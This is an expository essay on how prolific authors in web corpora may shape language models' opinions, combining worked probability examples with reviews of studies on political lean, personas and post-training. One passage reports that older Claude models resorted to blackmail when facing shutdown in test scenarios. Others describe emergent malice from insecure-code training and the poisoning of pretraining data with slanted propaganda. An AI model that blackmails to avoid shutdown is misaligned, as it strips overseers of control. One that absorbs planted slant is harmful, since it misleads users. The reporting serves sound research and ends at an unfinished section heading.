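No one seems to have published a measurement of how unequally authors contribute to a large web corpus. Such corpora usually store text by page instead of by author. Wettig and colleagues could label 200 billion tokens by topic and format because a classifier can infer both from a page's text and address, but the text and address don't reliably identify the author. Even when a source includes usernames, developers may remove them for privacy. Parmar and colleagues replaced Reddit usernames with random strings that distinguish the speakers within a conversation, but their description doesn't suggest that a reader could follow a person across conversations.

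Researchers could still measure this for Reddit by taking an archive that keeps usernames, applying the same filters as a real corpus, and counting the tokens that remain from each user. Comparing the most prolific users' share of tokens before and after filtering would show whether the filters increase or reduce their influence. For other forums, researchers would first have to extract usernames from the original web pages, and they would still be counting accounts instead of people.

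## How training counts authors by the amount they write

Pretraining weights authors by how much they write because developers measure a model's errors as an average over all the tokens in the corpus. Every token counts equally in that average, whoever wrote it.

An invented example shows how this weights opinions. A forum has 100 users, and ten of them write 80% of the text, roughly the concentration Wojcik and Hughes found on Twitter. Six of the ten prolific users think the city should ban cars from its centre, as do 18 of the other 90, so the ban is supported by 60% of the prolific users, 20% of the others and 24% of all users. Users within each group write equal amounts, all posts are the same length, and every post takes a side on the ban.

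### From average error to author weights

For each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability q to the token that actually came next, its error there is −log q. The error is zero when q is 1 and grows as q falls. Pretraining reduces the average error, L, over the whole corpus. Grouping the tokens by author doesn't change the average, so

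L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

Here Lₐ is the average error on author a's tokens, and the weight wₐ is author a's share of all tokens. In the example, each prolific user has a weight of 0.08, about 36 times the weight of each ordinary user (about 0.0022).

Now suppose that a post is about to come down for or against the ban, and nothing so far gives away who is writing. Supporters of the ban wrote this share of the posts:

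0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.52

If the model gives probability q to "for", its average error at this point is

−0.52 log q − 0.48 log(1 − q)

This error is smallest when q is 0.52, where it equals 0.69 using natural logarithms. A model that answered 0.24, the share of people who support the ban, would have an error of 0.87, and further training would move its answer towards 0.52. Training therefore penalises a model for representing the users accurately when their posts don't represent them accurately.

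The same reasoning applies to any piece of text. The best possible predictor of the corpus is a mixture of its authors:

Q(text) = w₁P₁(text) + w₂P₂(text) + … + wₙPₙ(text)

where Pₐ(text) is the probability that author a would write that text. (When posts differ in length, the weights need more care. A 1,000-word essay has as many words as twenty 50-word comments, but it may state its author's position only once.)

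In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) tested how close real networks come to such a mixture. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on artificial sequences from known sources, so they could calculate the best possible prediction. In one test, each sequence came from one of three families of sources, and the model had to infer which one. After four tokens, four-layer models' predictions were within about 0.005 bits of the best possible. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) also reports that a transformer with enough pretraining follows the ideal mixture almost exactly. Both studies used sources far simpler than a human writer.

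Models trained on contradictory statements provide further evidence. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with the right answer and once with a wrong answer produced by a consistent false rule. When the two answers were the same length, a model with 86 million parameters gave the right one 49% of the probability. In a similar experiment, models with up to 3 billion parameters gave it between 49% and 51%. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) found similar results after fine-tuning models on conflicting facts. GPT-2 XL, for example, gave the two versions average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41.

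Krestnikov's models ranked the false rule's answer above the right one in 72% of cases when the false rule supplied 60% of the examples, and in 90% of cases when it supplied 80%. The more common answer therefore tends to rank higher, but these rankings don't show that its probability matches its frequency.

When Krestnikov replaced the consistent false rule with random mistakes, the right answer's share rose to 59% in the 86-million-parameter model. Posts by a prolific writer who has argued for the same position for years are more like the consistent rule, so there is little reason to expect training to discount them.

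The text that a model learns from can also affect its answers to opinion questions. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) took BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, and trained a separate copy further on each of four outlets' coverage of the coronavirus pandemic. The outlets were CNN, Fox News, the New York Times and NPR. The adapted models' scores for survey answers correlated at 0.46 with the answers that each outlet's audience gave, compared with 0.27 for the original BERT. The study did not vary how much text each outlet contributed, so it doesn't test whether influence is proportional to volume.

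### When prolific posters shift the balance

In the example, the ban has the support of 24% of the users and 52% of the text. A general formula gives the size of this gap. Let v be the amount that each person writes about a subject, and let h be 1 for people who hold the view and 0 for everyone else. The view's share of the text is the mean of v·h divided by the mean of v, and its share of the population is the mean of h. Subtracting one from the other gives

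text share − population share = covariance of v and h / mean of v

If we measure text in units that make the mean 1, the covariance in the example is 0.52 − 0.24 = 0.28, so the gap is 28 percentage points. If prolific users supported the ban as often as everyone else, the covariance would be zero and supporters would write 24% of the text, no matter how unequally people wrote. Concentration therefore shifts the expected balance of opinion only if people who write more also hold different views.

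Concentration does magnify any difference that exists. The gap can also be written as

gap = r × (standard deviation of v / mean of v) × standard deviation of h

where r is the correlation between volume and view. In the example, this is 0.28 × 2.33 × 0.43. The middle term measures how unequally people write, and it can be much larger on real sites. For the lognormal distribution fitted earlier to Reddit comments, it is about 5.3. A correlation of only 0.1 would then move a view held by 24% of people by 23 points. A correlation of 0.01, like the one Kumar and colleagues found between posting and toxic behaviour, would move it by about 2.

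The covariance between a trait and how much people write has to be worked out separately for each trait. For political posts on Twitter in 2024, Törnberg's results suggest that it was small for party and larger for strength of partisan feeling.

Even when volume and opinion are unrelated, concentration leaves the average resting on fewer people. The *effective number of authors* measures this. It is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, and it gives the number of equally productive authors who would produce the same concentration:

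1 / (10 × 0.08² + 90 × 0.0022²) ≈ 15.5

Averaging the forum's opinions by amount of text is about as precise as averaging the opinions of 15 or 16 users who write equal amounts, even though the forum has 100 users. Suppose that each user, prolific or not, has a 24% chance of supporting the ban. Across many such forums, the share of text supporting the ban would average 24%, but in a single forum it would typically be off by about 11 percentage points (the square root of 0.24 × 0.76 / 15.5). If all 100 users wrote equally, it would typically be off by about 4 points.

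In a very large community, this kind of error is small. With 10 million commenters, the lognormal fitted to Reddit gives an effective number of about 340,000 and a typical error of less than a tenth of a point. The power law fitted to the same data gives an effective number of only about a thousand, because a single account could write a few percent of all comments. Even so, the typical error is between 1 and 2 points. Chance matters more for narrow subjects. If a dozen people wrote most of the available text about a rare medical device, what a model learned about patients' experience would depend heavily on who those people were.

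### How a prompt changes the weights

The figure of 52% applies only when nothing in the text hints at who is writing. A model predicts each token from the text before it, and that text is usually better evidence for some authors than for others. In the ideal mixture, an author's weight after a prompt is

new weight of author a = wₐPₐ(prompt) / sum of the same product over all authors

Suppose a prompt is ten times as likely to come from an ordinary user as from a prolific one, perhaps because it begins "I've never posted here before". The prolific users' combined weight was 0.80 and the ordinary users' 0.20. Multiplying the second by ten gives a ratio of 0.8 to 2, so the prolific users now have 29% of the weight and the ordinary users 71%. The predicted support for the ban is

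0.29 × 0.60 + 0.71 × 0.20 ≈ 0.31

A second, independent clue of the same strength would lower the prediction to about 22%. A prompt ten times as likely to come from a prolific user would raise it to 59%. The prediction would be exactly 24% if the prompt were 36 times as likely to come from an ordinary user, because that would cancel the difference in how much the two kinds of user write.

In effect, the best predictor weights each author by how much text they wrote that resembles the prompt. Someone who posts all day about football has almost no influence on its answer to a question about narcolepsy, while the most active members of a narcolepsy support group could have a great deal.

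*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training builds this calculation into the network once, and the network then reuses it on every prompt. The model doesn't work from a list of authors. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) similarly treats prompts as evidence about which of the concepts learned in pretraining applies.

Some models can tell individual writers apart. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave several models recent Reddit comments and asked for the username, with no web access and no list of candidates. The comments were too new to be in the pretraining data. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right account for 31% of them, and its accuracy depended strongly on how much the person had posted in that subreddit over the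 previous year:

| Posts and comments in the subreddit | Comments that Fable 5.2 attributed correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 1–50 | 13% |
| More than 500 | 69% |

Desai and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write comments in the style of particular accounts, giving it only each account's username and subreddit. They then asked the same model who had written each imitation. It named the target from at least one of two imitations for 45% of the accounts it had both rated as familiar and recognised from real comments, and for none of the accounts it had neither rated as familiar nor recognised.

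These results are good evidence that models learn prolific posters as individuals and can partly reproduce how they write. They don't measure how much those posters affect an answer to a neutral question. How much a person has posted recently is also only a rough guide to what a model has learned. Opus 5.5's rating of its familiarity with a username predicted its success better than the person's posting record did, perhaps because some prolific accounts are well represented in its training data and others are not.

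### Models as simulators of many writers

If a corpus has many authors, a model that predicts it well has to be able to continue a text as any of them might. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) was among the first papers to set out this idea. An online essay from the same year popularised a similar idea by calling language models "simulators", which can produce many different characters without being any of them.

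Andreas illustrated the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and a third believed both, even where the two conflicted. Each article had one author, whom the training data did not identify. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles and had it write new ones. Of these, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third. Halfway through an article, Andreas could identify the kind of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy.

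The network reproduced the mix of authors across its articles, but each article usually read as if one kind of author had written it. Similarly, if a model were trained on the example forum, about 52 of every 100 posts it wrote would argue for the ban and 48 against, rather than every post being lukewarm. Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect such a model, as a whole, to hold a belief about anything its authors disagree on. The experiment doesn't show how well a network reproduces very unequal shares, because the three kinds of author were equally common.

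Models may learn types of writer as well as individual writers. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that truthful writers share features, such as style, that a model can use to recognise a truthful "persona". In support, they found that training a model to answer some questions truthfully made it more truthful on unrelated topics. If political writers form types too, a prompt that sounds like one type could lead a model to express that type's opinions, including ones the prompt never mentions.

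*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. A model can predict a speaker's next words more easily if it infers the persona, so pretraining pushes the model to infer it. The paper warns that post-training may then assemble an assistant from fragments of many speakers, with values that nobody chose.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a current version of the simulator idea. In this account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, because predicting text such as a web forum requires simulating its participants. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. The paper uses this to explain why training a model to write insecure code can also make it express a wish to harm people. Insecure code is evidence about what kind of character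 the Assistant is, so training on it shifts weight towards malicious characters. A prompt shifts the weight on each character in a similar way, but the change from training lasts.

Other experiments support parts of this account:

- *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits. The patterns for four traits had formed within the first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining, and they could still change the model's behaviour after post-training.
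- *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that when researchers fine-tuned models on stories about human characters, the characters' traits could carry over to the Assistant.
- *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a conversation with a simulated user in distress during which Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from its Assistant persona, so context can still shift the weights after post-training.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is, and in particular whether a model's behaviour has sources other than the Assistant character. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) points out that post-training makes one character the default, so the model no longer draws evenly on all the characters it learned. Weighting authors by text volume therefore describes a pretrained model better than it describes a finished chatbot. None of these studies tests whether prolific posters contribute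 more to the Assistant than other people do.

### Dilution by other text

The calculations so far treat the forum as the whole corpus. Now suppose that its posts are 5% of the text about the car ban, and that in the other 95% support for the ban matches the population's 24%. The text share becomes

0.05 × 0.52 + 0.95 × 0.24 ≈ 0.25

The gap shrinks in proportion to the forum's share of the text, from 28 points to 1.4. If the forum supplied 15% of the text, which is the upper end of the earlier estimates for comments and forums in a filtered web corpus, the gap would be about 4 points.

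Dilution reduces the influence of prolific posters, but it doesn't necessarily make the corpus representative. Bloggers and journalists write much of the remaining text, and they may also differ from the public. If support for the ban were 40% in that text, support across the whole corpus would be about 41%, and nearly all of the error would come from outside the forum.

A prompt can also undo the dilution. If it looks like the start of a forum thread and is 19 times as likely to appear on the forum as elsewhere, the forum's weight rises from 5% to 50%, and predicted support for the ban rises to 38%. The same model could therefore give an answer close to public opinion when the prompt reads like an encyclopedia article, but much closer to the forum's opinion when it reads like a forum post.

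### Repetition, limited capacity and sampling

Real training departs from the ideal mixture in several ways. For example, developers sample some sources more often than others, which changes how much each author counts. If a developer sampled the prolific users' posts twice and everyone else's once, the share of the example text favoring the ban would rise from 52% to 56%. Removing half of the prolific users' posts as duplicates would lower it to 47%, if the removed posts had the same mix of opinions as the rest.

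Repetition also has diminishing returns. Once a model has memorised a passage, it predicts the passage with almost no error, so another copy changes the model very little. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a model's chance of recalling a fact rises roughly with the logarithm of how often the fact appears, so going from 10 appearances to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The study was about facts, but a slogan that one person pastes into a thousand threads may also have much less than a thousand times the effect of a single post.

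A network also has limited capacity, so it can't store a separate description of every author on the web, and training favours whatever reduces the average error most. In the example, learning one prolific user's habits reduces the average error 36 times as much as learning one ordinary user's, if the improvement per token is the same. Ordinary users can still have a large influence as a group when they write alike, because the model can learn their shared habits once.

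Small models may also be worse at using clues about the author. In one of Feder and Urbanke's tests, the sequences had a hidden structure that the model had to infer anew each time. Two-layer models did slightly worse than a predictor that ignored the structure, while eight-layer models with more training came close to the best possible predictions. By analogy, a model that can't tell ordinary users from prolific ones would stay near 52% even when the prompt contained a good clue.

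*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) found something similar. When asked to answer survey questions as members of particular groups, most of the models became only modestly better at matching those groups' opinions. The study tested models from 2022 and earlier, and newer ones may respond more strongly to such prompts.

The last departure comes after training, when software chooses tokens from the model's probabilities. Sampling at a *temperature* of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At a lower temperature t, the software raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to 1, which favours the likelier options. When t is close to zero, it almost always chooses the likeliest option. The table applies this to the car-ban example, treating the writer's position as a single choice.

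| Situation | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Always the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum text, no clue to the author | 52% for the ban | 54% | 100% |
| Prompt ten times likelier from an ordinary user | 31% | 17% | 0% |
| Forum is 5% of the text on the topic | 25% | 10% | 0% |

When the software always picks the most likely option, a view that 24% of people hold can appear in every answer or in none, depending on whether its share of the relevant text is above or below one half. Post-training can have a similar effect at any temperature. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single survey answer. Sampling such a model a thousand times would show which answer it gives most often, but almost nothing about how opinion was divided in the text it learned from.

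## What models trained on this text express

Models' political stances closely resemble those in their training text, and experiments show that changing the text can change the stances. No study seems to have traced these effects to prolific posters, because researchers have counted documents, websites or news outlets instead of authors.

### The political content of training data

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) compared three families of open models with the text used to train them. The families, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, have training data that do not overlap. The researchers randomly sampled English documents, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. "Neutral" covered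 both centrist documents and those with no political content.

| Data | Used for | Documents | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio of left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, intermediate stage | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
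| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, most of all in the post-training data. But only about 5% of pretraining documents and 2.5% of post-training documents leaned either way.

The classifier made many mistakes. On 2,923 news articles that people had labelled, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true ratios could be higher than those in the table. It also labelled 14% of the neutral articles as left or right. This last error rate must be much lower on ordinary web pages, since the classifier labelled only 6% of Dolma 3 as left or right, but some of that 6% is probably neutral. On 145 political documents from Dolma, it did better, finding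 81% of the left-leaning ones and 89% of the right-leaning ones.

Ceron and colleagues also checked the result without the classifier by counting articles from news outlets with a known political leaning. Left-leaning outlets supplied more articles than right-leaning ones in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb. Part of the imbalance may therefore come from professional journalists rather than forum users.

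### How closely models match their training data

The researchers then measured stances on eight policy issues, including migration, social welfare and environmental protection. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each political document supported or opposed a policy. A dataset's stance on the policy was

(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

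A dataset with 30 supporting documents and 10 opposing ones has a stance of 0.5. People also found some of these judgements difficult. Two annotators agreed well on environmental protection (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but only moderately on restrictive financial policy (0.48).

The researchers measured the models' stances using 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week. Each model responded to every statement 2,160 times, 30 times for each combination of six wordings and 12 sets of instructions.

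Most of the models supported a larger welfare state, environmental protection and a liberal society, and opposed free-market economics and restrictions on migration. Across the eight issues, the correlation between a model's stances and those of its training data averaged 0.88. It was 0.92 for the base version of Olmo 3 (trained on Dolma 3), 0.88 for Falcon 2 (RefinedWeb) and 0.66 for Pythia (The Pile). The Pythia correlation was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers.

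Each correlation is based on only eight data points, so it is imprecise. Falcon 2's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98. The corpora also express very similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would probably match another model's corpus almost as well as its own.

Text and models could also agree because of a shared cause, such as public opinion. If most people favour cheap childcare and clean rivers, those preferences might appear in web pages, example answers and model outputs. Ceron and colleagues did not compare the models with public opinion, and they describe their result as a correlation that does not establish causation.

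The study also doesn't show how many people hold each view. A forum page with posts by fifty people counts as one document, while fifty articles by one blogger count as fifty. Dolma 3 has 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, but the left-leaning documents could come from a few prolific writers or from many occasional ones.

### Training data or public opinion

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) compared models with the public in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, using a survey on 32 US Supreme Court cases about subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. At least 1,500 Americans had said whether they agreed with the Court in each case. The researchers asked eight models the same questions, 30 times each.

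To measure a corpus's stance, researchers searched it for keywords from each case and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the Court's decision. For a case about lethal injection, they found 206 documents in Dolma, the predecessor of Dolma 3.

The researchers had the exact pretraining corpus for only two of the models, both versions of OLMo. These models' answers correlated with the stances in that corpus, Dolma, at 0.63 and 0.57, but not significantly with public opinion. The results for other models were less clear. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with a stand-in for its unpublished corpus and at 0.48 with Democratic respondents, a difference small enough to be due to chance. T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the public as a whole.

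A weakness of the study is that a language model, Llama, rated the documents. If Llama's own leanings affected its ratings, the corpora would look more like language models than they are. On 80 documents, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with those of human annotators, so such a bias is possible. GPT-4o, whose training data is secret, also matched three public corpora better than it matched the survey respondents. Most web corpora may have similar politics, but a bias shared by language models could produce the same result. Ceron and colleagues' results carry a similar risk because they used GPT-5.4 mini.

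When people who write more hold different views from the rest of the public, weighting views by text volume should produce a gap between a corpus and public opinion. But lawyers, journalists and campaigners probably write most of the documents about Supreme Court cases, so prolific forum posters may contribute little to this particular gap.

### What earlier studies found

Older research made post-training look like the source of models' liberal lean. Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 survey questions. Their score is 1 when a model gives each answer as often as the group does. OpenAI's ada, a base model, scored 0.810 with conservatives and 0.798 with liberals. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, scored 0.683 with conservatives and 0.721 with liberals. Models trained on human feedback shifted toward the views of liberal,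 educated and wealthy people.

Ceron and colleagues' results suggest that much of it comes earlier, because the pretraining corpora and most of the base models already leaned left. The small differences in ada's scores are weak evidence against this, because a base model that spreads its answers almost evenly will score best with whichever group's answers are most divided, whatever it has learned about politics.

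All nine models that Santurkar and colleagues tested poorly matched the opinions of people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. This was also true of the four base models, so human feedback can't be the only cause. If these groups write little of what is online, the weighting of training data by volume of text would explain the mismatch, but the researchers did not measure who wrote that data.

Chu and colleagues trained copies of BERT on coverage from different news outlets and found that the models matched an audience's survey answers more closely when that audience read its news online. The correlation was 0.54 for the New York Times, where 59% of the audience got its news mainly from the web, and 0.38 for Fox News, where 22% did. A newsroom is tiny compared with its audience, yet its text partly predicts what the audience thinks, perhaps because people choose outlets they agree with.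 It is uncertain whether forum posts also predict what lurkers think, since lurkers may stay silent because they disagree with the people who post.

### Experiments that change the text

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) reports an early experiment that continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of partisan news and Reddit posts. On a political questionnaire, the models generally shifted toward the leaning of the text they were trained on, but they did not become extreme partisans. On the questionnaire's economic scale, which runs from −10 to 10, news moved the models by 0.90 points and social media by 0.61.

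Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a much more prolific source in *State media control influences large language models*. China's Publicity Department writes scripts that newspapers across the country publish as news. The researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus, for long passages from these scripts and from articles on a state-backed news app. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share with matches ranged from 3% to 24%.

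Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so counting documents per website would have missed most of this concentration. Prolific posters whose messages other people copy would be just as hard to detect.

Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on Chinese text, then gave it ordinary post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. Unscripted articles on the same topics from state-controlled media also made the answers more favourable, as did random Chinese web pages, but both had less effect than the scripted articles. The researchers suggest that consistent phrasing makes scripted material easier for a model to learn, which fits Krestnikov's results.

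This experiment probably overstates the effect the same articles would have in an ordinary corpus. Llama 2 had seen relatively little Chinese, and the new articles came after the rest of its pretraining instead of being mixed in with other text. The 80% figure also measures how often the answers became more favourable, not how much more favourable they became.

Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models. When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions about other subjects. Across 37 countries, models also tended to describe a government more favourably in its own country's language when that country had less press freedom.

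A single source can dominate more easily in a language with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supplied 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, the highest share of any language it examined. A few prolific bloggers could also have an unusually large influence in such a language.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) changed the text that models saw throughout pretraining instead of adding more at the end. Even a very small share of slanted text changed which of two rival companies the models favoured. Ordinary post-training then removed most of the shift in the larger models, though the largest had only 1.3 billion parameters.

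Relatively few web pages compare two particular companies, so a little slanted text can be a large share of what a model is trained on about them. The same amount of text about abortion or immigration would be a much smaller share of the material on those topics and should have a smaller effect.

### Whether models followed X to the right

Between 2020 and 2024, the partisan balance of political posts on X swung by about 50 points towards Republicans. If the heaviest posters on X determined models' opinions, models trained on newer text should also have moved right.

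No one seems to have tested this directly, but the corpora Ceron and colleagues studied come from different years. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was 2.55 in The Pile (2020), 2.27 in RefinedWeb (2023), and 1.77 in Dolma 3 (2025). This looks like a move to the right, but the corpora also differ in their sources and filters, so the decline may have nothing to do with changes in what people wrote.

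The models' answers don't show a move to the right. Answers from Olmo 3, trained on the newest corpus, opposed restrictions on migration, while those from Pythia, trained on the oldest, slightly supported them. This difference doesn't establish a move to the left, because Pythia's answers were erratic, and three models from different developers are too few to show a trend.

The simplest explanation is that these corpora contain little text from X. Common Crawl supplies 97% of Dolma 3's documents, according to Graf and colleagues, and X restricts outside developers' access to its posts. News and reference works would also dilute any posts that were included. Post-training could push in the opposite direction, since Olmo 3's example answers lean strongly left, but it can't be the whole explanation because the base version already had left-leaning stances.

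If X's posts are mostly missing from the corpora, this comparison is a poor test of whether prolific posters influence models, because heavy posters on open forums and blogs could still have an effect. Grok would be a better test, because xAI can train it on X's public posts. But xAI adjusts Grok's behaviour after pretraining, and Waight and colleagues note that the company has acknowledged a change that steered Grok towards a particular political topic. So researchers would need to compare base versions of Grok from before and after the swing.

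Comparisons between different companies' models are even harder to interpret. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* explains that a developer's region affects its choice of training data, the languages its models support and the moderation rules it applies. A difference between Grok and a Chinese model could come from any of these.

Some evidence suggests that models can follow a political change when the relevant text is in their training data. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* divided its collections of partisan text at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump took office. Models trained on the later text generally ended up further from the political centre. In at least one exception, RoBERTa was further left on economic questions after training on the later right-leaning Reddit posts than after training on the earlier ones.

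### How far post-training replaces what pretraining left

In Olmo 3, post-training mostly strengthened stances that the base model already had. The correlation between the model's stances and those in its training data was about 0.91 after pretraining, 0.96 after training on example answers and 0.93 after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The direction of its stances stayed the same throughout. The example answers expressed significantly stronger stances than the pretraining data on five of the eight issues.

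Ceron and colleagues conclude that pretraining had already established the match between data and model. But Olmo 3's pretraining and post-training data lean the same way, so the model can't be used to tell which would prevail if they leaned different ways.

In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues provide better evidence that post-training can change a model's stances. They trained the same base models on two sets of example answers and asked the models 550 questions about 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration. The WildChat set contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides, and the Alpaca set contains machine-generated tasks and answers.

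After training on WildChat, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 was 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration. It reached roughly that level within the first 9% of training. After training on Alpaca, it was one point more likely to be neutral and 15 points more likely to support immigration. The two versions had the same pretraining, so the example answers in the two datasets must account for the difference.

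Later training on pairs of better and worse answers usually had less effect, because both answers in a pair tended to take a similar stance. But one method raised support on the topic of climate change by 27 points.

Language models wrote the answers in both WildChat and Alpaca, so the most prolific author of post-training data may be another model. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that preferences can pass from one model to another when the second is trained on the first one's output. A view that one model learned from prolific posters could therefore reach a newer model that was not trained on their posts.

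The same paper found in controlled experiments that post-training amplifies imbalances of opinion in the corpus. But Graf and colleagues found that post-training weakened the preferences they had introduced, so the effect probably depends on what the post-training data contains and how developers use it.

What a model is later trained to do also seems to affect which values it keeps. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) began with models that had learned compassion towards animals late in pretraining. Training them to be helpful weakened this value, while training them to write code preserved it. A chatbot may therefore lose some of the opinions it absorbed from forums and keep others, depending on its post-training.

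*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined models from seven families and found separate internal patterns for five kinds of moral concern. The patterns formed during pretraining, and post-training only strengthened or weakened them. A model needs such patterns to predict what people with different morals will write, so having them doesn't show which morals it will express as an assistant.

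Post-training may have the least effect in situations that its examples don't cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why older Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced shutdown in fictional scenarios. Most of the models' safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the scenarios they acted on their own using software tools. The researchers think the models treated each scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in such stories.

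Two results support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, additional training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good results.

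Opinions learned from prolific posters might resurface in a similar way, for example when someone asks a chatbot to continue a forum thread about an obscure subject. The experiments tested how an AI behaves, not its political opinions, so this is only a possibility.

When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios much like those in a test, it misbehaved less on that test but did no better on separate audits. A chatbot that gives balanced answers to a standard political questionnaire might likewise have learned to be balanced only on questionnaires, which is a reason to be careful with tests of political neutrality.

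### Testing the effect of prolific authors

The most direct test would be to train one model on an unaltered corpus and another on the same corpus with a limit on the amount of text from each author. No one seems to have published such an experiment. The closest studies vary the mix of opinions in the text without identifying who wrote it.

A limit would also make the corpus smaller and could change its mix of subjects. Researchers would therefore need to train a third model on a corpus with the same amount of text removed at random from each community and month. The second and third corpora would then be the same size and cover similar subjects, but only the second would contain a smaller share of text by prolific authors.

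Suppose the limit is c times the amount that the median user writes, and users' output follows a lognormal distribution. The fraction of the text that remains is

Φ(ln c / σ − σ) + c·e^(−σ²/2) × (1 − Φ(ln c / σ))

The first term is the text from users below the limit, and the second is the text kept from users above it. For the distribution fitted earlier to Reddit comments (σ = 1.84), a limit of ten times the median would leave 47% of the text. The share written by the most active 10% of users would fall from 71% to 39%.

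If 60% of those users and 20% of everyone else held a view, that view's share of the forum's text would fall from 48% to 36%. It would still be overrepresented, since only 24% of all users would hold it. If forums supplied 15% of the corpus and the rest of the text stayed the same, the view's share of the corpus would fall by less than two percentage points. Random differences between training runs could easily hide an effect that small, so researchers would have to train several models on each corpus. They could also train on forum text alone or use prompts that resemble forum posts, which should make the effect larger.

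Researchers would also need questions on which prolific and occasional posters disagree. They could find these by surveying a site's users, including lurkers. They could then check whether the limit moved a model's answers towards those of all users, both before and after identical post-training.

The corpus would also need usernames, which some Reddit archives have but most web corpora lack. A limit based on websites or pages would be a poor substitute because it would treat an article and its commenters as one author. Graf and colleagues detected comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from a recent crawl.

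Waight and colleagues say that training many large models from scratch on different mixtures of text is prohibitively expensive. The same experiment with smaller models would be affordable, since Graf and colleagues pretrained their 1.3-billion-parameter model in about nine hours on four servers. But the results might not apply to commercial chatbots, because post-training removed more of the slant from Graf and colleagues' larger models than from their smaller ones.

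## Whether values learned this way can be called human values

Some AI researchers think training on human writing has made it much easier to build safe AI systems. To predict what people write, a model has to learn the concepts and values their writing expresses, so developers don't have to define those values from scratch. But if a small group wrote most of the text, the model might learn that group's values rather than everyone's.

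### The hopeful argument

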